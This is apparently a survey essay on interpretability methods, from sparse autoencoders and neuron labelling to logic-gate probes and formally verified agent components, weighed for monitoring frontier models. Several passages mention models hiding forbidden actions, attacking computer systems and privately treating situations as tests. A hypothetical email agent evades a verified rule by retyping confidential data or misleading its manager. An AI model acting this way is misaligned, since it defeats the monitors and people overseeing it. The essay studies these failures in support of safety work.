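An SAE lists what a model represents at one point, but not how earlier layers computed it or what later layers do with it. The list is also incomplete, because the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the rest of a model has to work from activations rebuilt by one of the best SAEs of the time, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers tended to report this damage in a way that made it look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much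 more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because early improvements take less computation. Later SAEs may lose less, but tracing a circuit requires inserting several at once, which adds to the damage.

The features can also be unreliable. Some never activate, and others duplicate each other. In a larger SAE, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A general feature may miss cases that a more specific one has absorbed. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Two SAEs trained from different random starts can learn different features from the same model, which makes it harder to argue that either set is the one the model uses.

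### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A *transcoder* also has many features, few of which are active at once, but it predicts a neuron layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding an activation. A researcher can therefore see what turns a feature on and what the feature adds to the output. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later neuron layer, so one feature can replace a series of near-copies in different layers.

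After replacing all the neuron layers with transcoders, researchers can draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature adds to another. For example, a feature with a value of 2 contributes 1 to another feature if the connection between them has a strength of 0.5. These contributions add up exactly only because the researchers freeze every attention pattern and rescaling factor at the value it had on that prompt.

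*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and then promoted "Austin". Swapping in features for California made the model answer "Sacramento", which showed that the original model used the intermediate answer. The graph alone left this uncertain, because a transcoder learns only to match a layer's output and might do so by different steps.

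The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good graph covers only one prompt, and a different question about capitals might use a different route. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained error node.

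### Splitting the weights

Other researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output. For example, a part might add inputs 1 and 2 and write twice the total to output 2. On the inputs 3, 1 and 5, it would add 8 to output 2 and nothing to the other outputs.

The same matrix has many such splits, and most don't help a reader. *Singular value decomposition*, the standard method, reproduces the matrix exactly, but nearly every part reads from every input and writes to every output. Yan and colleagues, who split GPT-2 Small into sparse parts, give up exactness so that each part has few connections. Their method first runs some text through the model to find where errors matter least. If an input is nearly always zero, a wrong weight on it does little harm, so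 the method uses its limited number of connections elsewhere. They also tested a version that needs no text and treats all inputs as equally important. It could be useful for comparing a model at many points during training.

They compared their method with transcoders and with VPD, which learns parts of the weights together with a selector for the parts each input needs. In tests that replaced a single matrix, their method damaged the model's predictions as little as the others did, while using less than 1% as much text. Its circuits also usually needed fewer connections. They left the original version of VPD out of the circuit comparison because it changed the model's predictions too much.

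A good circuit score in these tests means that the circuit accounts for the edited model, whose behavior is close but not identical to the original's. The parts also describe only what happens inside a matrix. Between matrices, a transformer applies nonlinear functions, so the parts of one matrix interact before they reach the next.

### Whether plain neurons are readable

All these methods assume that a model's own neurons are poor units to study. If that is wrong, researchers can skip the second network and its errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues give evidence against the assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that circuits made of plain neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of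 neurons carried out steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. An attribution graph had shown much the same steps, but only after researchers trained a replacement for every neuron layer.

Cammarata makes a much broader claim and supports it with new work on the old examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 made sense, which Cammarata blames on faults in the architecture and weak tools. When the model was retrained with later improvements to the architecture, but on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

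Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look confused have grown by small, reasonable steps, a pattern the essay calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both contain.

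The audit of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools, and standards have all changed since then. Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

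The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues reports more careful measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, each doubling of training computation lowers a language model's loss by about 3.4%, so this damage would undo a little less than one doubling. Under the same law, the tenfold to hundredfold setback that Bushnaq estimated for SAEs would raise the loss by 12–26%. This rough comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Bushnaq's estimate concerns replacing all the information the model holds about a token at a given point in the network, whereas the neuron experiment left much of the model unchanged.

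Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the alternatives were random passages, so a vague description like "ships" might do well. A harder test was to guess a neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the neuron's real values with these guesses at its stronger activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The researchers say that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings, and that their descriptions are most precise where a neuron fires strongly.

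Shone and Dunlap answered two other standard objections to studying neurons: that the meaning of activations seems to change between layers, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were indeed spread out, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a reader could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

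Several researchers think Cammarata's essay promises too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

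Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't necessarily conflict, because labeling a neuron doesn't explain what the network does with it. The difference can be large, as in the learned Game of Life circuit, where the gates are known but the rule is hard to see. The new evidence weakens the case for training a special model just to get meaningful parts, but not the case for training one to prove things about it.

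### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, under priorities that Lindsey announced in December 2026. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent.

One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Safety teams have relied on models' written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without it than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI reported a similar decline in how much people can learn from what its models write between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators need to know what information a model was using when it acted.

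Some of the new tools translate activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description has to contain information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors used the method to find cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so.

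The descriptions are easy to read, but training doesn't reward them for being true. A false statement could persist if the second copy learned to decode information from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. A description also doesn't show the steps that led the model to the activation.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's earlier pivot. Together with Anthropic's change, that pivot shows that two of the best-equipped teams expect more from partial explanations in the near term, but not that a full explanation is impossible. An investigator can use a tool that is sometimes wrong by treating its output as a lead to check, but such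 a tool can't provide a guarantee.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations for decisions that can ruin lives. For certain decisions of this kind, she proposed that nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

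1. Explanations of black boxes are unreliable.
2. An interpretable model is often just as accurate.

Rudin supports the claim about explanations by arguing that an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, while one that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, it misleads people in one case out of ten, and they can't tell which cases those are.

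Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a simple formula and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that race might have been useful in the formula only because it is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS might use in a way the formula couldn't capture. An approximation therefore can't show whether COMPAS treats people fairly.

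The same example supports the claim about accuracy. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A program that searches for optimal rule lists found this one, which predicts rearrest within two years about as well:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
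- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such rules. Many different models usually fit a table of data about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one.

Later results on tabular data mostly support Rudin's claim. Yue and Jha's logic networks ranked ahead of conventional neural networks on average. They did far worse on measurements of printed letters, but Rudin's claim concerns data whose columns are meaningful on their own, and a reader learns little from a single measurement of a letter's shape. A developer can't know in advance whether a simple model will be good enough, but can usually find out by training one, which takes little compute on tabular data.

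For language, the premise that interpretable models can match dense ones in accuracy doesn't hold for now. Sparse transformers need far more computation than dense models of similar ability, and the gate network for translation did worse than a very small transformer. Steerling-8B comes closest, but most of its computation happens in ordinary dense layers. Rudin's rule doesn't forbid dense language models where no interpretable model performs equally well, but it also gives no guidance on what to do with them.

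The premise about explanations is also weaker for language models than for COMPAS. Rudin's dilemma applies most strongly to a second model that imitates the original's outputs. Researchers who study neurons or circuits can change a part of the original model and check whether the output changes as they predicted. A true explanation can also be much shorter than the model without replacing it. For example, the label "multiplier" can describe a circuit of 320 gates.

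In practice, few explanations of language models are that good. SAEs and transcoders don't fully reproduce the activations or outputs they approximate, and two circuits that share almost no connections can both pass the usual tests. If a bank refused someone a loan on a language model's advice, an attribution graph could suggest what influenced the advice, but it couldn't establish that nothing else did. A rule list could establish that, provided the bank actually used it to decide.

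### The approaches side by side

Models designed to be readable can be explained more exactly than dense transformers interpreted after training, but they are smaller or less capable. The sizes in the table aren't directly comparable because a gate holds much less information than a weight. The last column mixes different measures of coverage because nobody has applied the same measure to all of these approaches.

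| Approach | Largest model reached | Main cost | Exactness of the account | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate networks | 61 million gates, for small photographs | Slow training and lower accuracy on hard tasks, but very cheap to run | Exact | Every gate, though most gates in large circuits have no label |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a similar dense model | Exact for the weights, approximate for pruned circuits | 15% of nonzero weights robustly described in the best model tested |
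| Concept models | 8 billion weights | Labelling the training text, and slightly worse performance in small tests | Exact only from the concept layer to the output | 87.6% of the output by Guide Labs' measure, including unlabelled concepts |
| SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet | A second network for each point studied | Approximate | Activations at the chosen points |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replacements for the neuron layers, then work on each prompt | Approximate | One prompt at a time, with satisfying results on about a quarter |
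| Weight decomposition | 27 billion weights, but only one matrix; all 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small | Little or no text, plus some further training for a whole model | Approximate | The matrices replaced |
| Plain neurons | Trillions of weights | Writing and testing the labels | Exact for the neurons, approximate for the labels | About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, by a preliminary estimate |
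| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Training two copies of the model | Approximate, and sometimes possibly false | One activation at a time |

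## Which parts of frontier AI work could run on readable logic

No readable design can replace a frontier model today, but some could do smaller jobs inside or around one. A developer's *frontier workload* is everything it computes to train, run and monitor its most capable models. The *alignment-relevant share* is the part of that computation whose failure would matter most for safety, however small it is. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's email. It uses most of its computation to read messages and draft replies, and very little to decide whether to send a confidential file to an outsider. A wrong decision about the file could do much more harm than a clumsy reply, so the alignment-relevant share includes that decision but not most of the drafting.

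A developer could replace the whole model with a readable one, or replace only a component, such as a step that makes a decision about a file. The developer could also keep the dense model and check it from outside, in which case people could read the check but not the model.

### What a readable part would cost

If a developer moves a share s of its computation to a design that needs m times as much, its bill is multiplied by

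(1 − s) + s × m.

For weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues estimate that m is between 100 and 1,000.

| Share moved | Bill at m = 100 | Bill at m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 0.1% | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 10.99 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 100.9 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

At m = 100, moving 1% of the work to readable logic nearly doubles the total cost. A developer willing to pay 10% more could move about 0.1% of the work, or about 0.01% at m = 1,000. These costs rule out replacing the model or any large component of it, but developers could still replace small parts.

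The alignment-relevant share of the work may be larger than it looks. Suppose the email agent processes 100,000 tokens in a day, and only 1,000 of them state its decisions. A separate model that makes those decisions would also have to read the other 99,000, because the reason not to send a file could be in any of them. Reading a token takes a transformer about as much computation as writing one. If the separate model were sparse and as capable as the main one, the bill would therefore be about 100 times higher, whereas it would only double if the model processed just the 1,000 decision tokens. The dense model could give it a short summary instead, but then its decisions would depend on a model that nobody can read.

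Training makes this worse, because a model that handles only 1% of requests still needs all of its training. Training one therefore only makes sense for jobs that need much less ability than the main model has.

The calculation also assumes that the readable design can do the job. Finished gate networks can have an m far below 1, but nobody has trained one to do most of this work.

An external check adds computation, because the original model still runs in full. The extra computation can be acceptable if the check is very small.

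### Logic gates that monitor a language model

Developers already check models with *probes*, small classifiers that scan a model's internal activations for signs of something specific, such as attempted misuse. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so a person can't tell from the weights why it raised an alarm. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) introduced probes that each consist of a few logic gates. They were tested on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 42 layers, using sparse autoencoders that others had trained for it.

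GateWatch first turns the autoencoders' features into bits. A feature fires on a token if its value is above a threshold. GateWatch records whether each feature fired on the last token, on any token, and on at least two tokens. With about 16,000 features in each layer, this gives roughly two million bits for every text.

The system then keeps the bits that differ most between the two classes. For example, a bit that is on for 70% of spam and 10% of other messages scores 0.6. Like a greedy tree builder, this method can miss bits that are useful only together, as in an XOR.

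GateWatch has three ways to build a rule from the selected bits:

- *Compile* trains a weighted sum, rounds the weights to whole numbers and uses chip-design software to translate the result into gates. The mail filter's neuron, for example, could become its two-gate rule. It then removes the gates that matter least for accuracy.
- *Search* uses PySR, the symbolic regression tool, to look for short formulas made of AND, OR, XOR and NOT.
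- *Train* uses gradient descent on a logic gate network whose gates start out as wires.

In the main tests, Search and Compile could use at most five gates per rule. A rule that size has at most six inputs, so a 64-row table describes it completely.

### How accurate the rules are

Spanioli and David compared the rules with existing probes on 24 tasks, including detecting spam, judging grammar and recognising correct answers to science questions. The table shows average accuracy.

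| Probe | What it could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Weighted sum over 16,000 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Search, up to five gates | All layers and tokens | 80.49% |
| Compile, up to five gates | All layers and tokens | 78.48% |
| Train | All layers and tokens | 78.42% |
| Search, up to five gates | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

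The rules from Search used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. They did at least as well as the 16,000-feature probe on 10 of the 24 tasks and trailed it by 1.17 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But they could draw on every layer and token, while that probe used only the last token in one layer. With equal access, the rules were 7.64 points behind. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than either, and Spanioli and David didn't test how much wider access would improve it.

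The logic itself barely reduced accuracy. When Spanioli and David gave ordinary classifiers the same bits that the Search rules used, the classifiers scored between 80.39% and 80.61%. A harder problem is that a few bits may not contain enough information. In an earlier experiment on recognising sad tweets, the system kept eight bits, and 95% of the examples had a pattern of bits that occurred with both labels. No classifier can label all of those examples correctly. With 128 bits the share fell to 0.2%, but most of the patterns in the test set had not appeared in training.

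Train was the most accurate of the three methods on 4 tasks, Search on 12 and Compile on 8. Gradient descent is useful when there are too many possible circuits to search, but a program can search circuits of five gates quite well. GateWatch is therefore better evidence for using small Boolean rules than for training them as gate networks.

The rules take very little compute to run. An average one needs about 14,000 multiplications per token, while Gemma-2-9B needs about 9 billion, roughly 660,000 times as many. With 1,000 monitors running, the model produced text at 97–98% of its normal speed. Most of the 1,000 were synthetic copies with different features, so this experiment measured speed, not accuracy. With simple weighted sums computed through the layers in the same way, the model ran at 95–96% of its normal speed, so the gates account for only a little of the efficiency.

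### Readable rules with unreadable inputs

A person can find faults in a rule this small by reading it. GateWatch's spam rule combines several signs of spam, such as offers of insurance or loans, but also requires a feature related to handling media. If that feature doesn't fire, the rule never flags the message, however many other signs are present. A reader can see this gap and look for spam that the rule would miss. The same gap could go unnoticed in a weighted sum over thousands of activations.

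A reader can follow a rule's logic and still not know why it works, because its inputs can be hard to interpret. The inputs are features that an autoencoder extracted from a dense model, and another language model wrote their labels. One rule for judging whether sentences are grammatical was right 80.0% of the time, more often than any other probe in the comparison. It uses three features, including one labeled as relating to financial performance and scientific findings and another to legal terms, neither of which has an obvious connection to grammar. The labels may be wrong, or the grammatical sentences in the data may differ from the others in some way that these features pick up.

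The bits aren't always reproducible either. When Spanioli and David ran the probes in different software, 14 of 7,014 predictions changed, probably because rounding in the dense model moved some features across their thresholds.

The rules also did worse on the kind of task that matters most for alignment. On 13 tasks that depend mainly on which concepts appear in a text, such as detecting spam or sentiment, the Search rules beat the 16,000-feature probe by an average of 2.57 points. On 11 tasks that depend on reasoning or on how sentences relate to each other, they trailed it by an average of 5.58 points. One of these tasks was to judge whether an excuse for not doing something was valid. The rule scored 72.2%, compared with 80.7% for the 16,000-feature probe and 87.1% for the best probe on raw activations. Detecting deception is probably closer to the second group, since whether a statement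 is a lie depends on how it compares with what the speaker believes.

A developer could still use such rules as a first check that takes little compute, flagging text on topics such as weapons or malware and passing it to a stronger monitor or a person. But Spanioli and David tested the rules only on fixed datasets, not on agents at work. They also haven't tested whether people understand the rules better than a list of the largest weights in a weighted sum.

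### A sparse model for one behaviour

A sparse model could show more of the computation than a probe does. Gao and colleagues have suggested bridging a sparse model to a dense one and training the sparse model only on text about a single behaviour, such as refusing requests. So far, they have tested bridges only on simple properties of Python code.

To try it, a developer could collect requests that the dense model refuses and similar ones that it answers, train the sparse model and its bridges on them, and look for the circuit that leads to a refusal. The developer would then use the circuit to predict which unusual requests the dense model handles wrongly, and test those predictions on the dense model.

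The extra computation might be acceptable. Suppose a small dense model could learn this one behaviour with 0.01% of the computation used to train the main model. That figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. With m between 100 and 1,000, a sparse version would need 1–10% of the main model's training computation. The developer would do this training once for each new model, not for every request.

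It could be much higher, because a narrow behaviour can require broad knowledge. A request to mix two cleaning products is dangerous only if the mixture gives off a toxic gas, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask about overdoses in the same words. A sparse model trained only on refusals probably wouldn't learn enough chemistry or medicine to judge these cases. It could instead receive the dense model's judgement through a bridge. Its circuit would then show that the model refuses whenever a "harmful" signal is on, but the steps that produced the signal would still be in the dense layers.

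Narrow training text also makes it easier to find the wrong rule, as happened with Drori's pronoun circuits. For refusals, the cases that distinguish a good rule from a bad one may be rare or new kinds of attack, which the developer is least likely to have collected.

### Programs written by language models

A dense model can also write a program that does the work. An agent that has to sort 10,000 invoices could read each one, or write a short script and run it. People can inspect the script without knowing how the model came up with it. The readable code replaces part of the model's work and usually takes far less compute to run.

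Code is only useful as a safeguard if someone checks it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, notes that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, so they need other ways to make sure the programs are correct. Tests may not be enough. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without also changing what the program did, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place.

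A formal proof can cover every input, and a simple program called a *proof checker* can check it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that the model writing the proofs doesn't need to be reliable, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and is itself verified.

The largest demonstration so far is a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project built on *fuzz tests*, which run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude replaced this sampling with proofs that cover every input up to a certain size.

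EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 test programs, no input under 64 megabytes leads to a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) run to 180 million lines, which would take a person almost six years to read at one line per second. The checker has already verified them, so a person needs to read only the statement each proof establishes and the description of the computer it assumes.

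These libraries already existed, and Claude changed their code only to fix bugs. The project therefore shows that AI can verify real software on a large scale, which makes it plausible that AI could also verify programs it writes itself. The proofs assume a fairly simple computer, with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a program on x86, a much more widely used kind of processor. Both proofs cover the machine code that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result.

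### What a proof has to say

A program can be wrong without crashing. A proof that a mail filter never crashes would be correct but useless if the filter let every message through. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

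Proofs can also cover correct behaviour, but someone has to define it. In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) describes how AI agents at the security company Trail of Bits helped build a mathematical model of a specialised virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs programs. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of the virtual machine's core library are correct.

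The definition of a correct result is easy to leave out. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of small programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% stated no condition that the result had to meet, and only 1.9% referred to a separate definition of the correct result. The model was never asked for such conditions, so leaving them out wasn't a failure on its part, but the 99.1% figure shows very little about whether the programs gave the right answers.

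A weak specification causes the same trouble. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. They also built a system in which every verified program had to meet a separate specification. About 11% of these programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and about 15% on another, probably because many of the specifications, which a language model had also written, didn't fully capture the task.

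Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. A developer who lets a dense model write both the program and its specification still has to read the specification. It is far shorter than the program and its proof, but reading it takes careful judgement.

### Planning and judgement

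Verified programs could take over the parts of an agent system that follow clear rules, such as permissions, spending limits and records of what the agent did. These parts matter a lot for safety and take almost no computation. AI can already help improve them. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the company's software for building agents. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes, though they point out that finding bugs doesn't prove the remaining code correct.

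For the email agent, a program might send a file to an outsider only if the file isn't marked confidential or a manager has approved it. This rule needs two input bits and one logic gate. With enough work, a developer might prove that the agent has no other way to send a file. The proof would hold whatever the dense model output, so people could rely on the proof without understanding the model.

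But the agent could still retype the confidential figures in an ordinary message, or give the manager a false reason to approve the file, and the program would follow its rule in both cases. To block the message, the program would have to recognise the same information in different words, and nobody knows how to write an exact rule for that. Someone would have to notice that the agent was misleading the manager to prevent the approval, and the deception might be part of a plan the agent had formed many messages earlier.

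Developers could make the rule stricter, for example by blocking all messages to outsiders, but then the agent couldn't do much of its job. The more freedom the agent needs, the more its safety depends on how it plans and what it judges acceptable. These abilities draw on most of what the model has learned, so a readable replacement would have to be nearly as capable as the model itself. Building it would therefore take nearly as much effort as replacing the whole model, even if these decisions take up only 1% of the agent's tokens.
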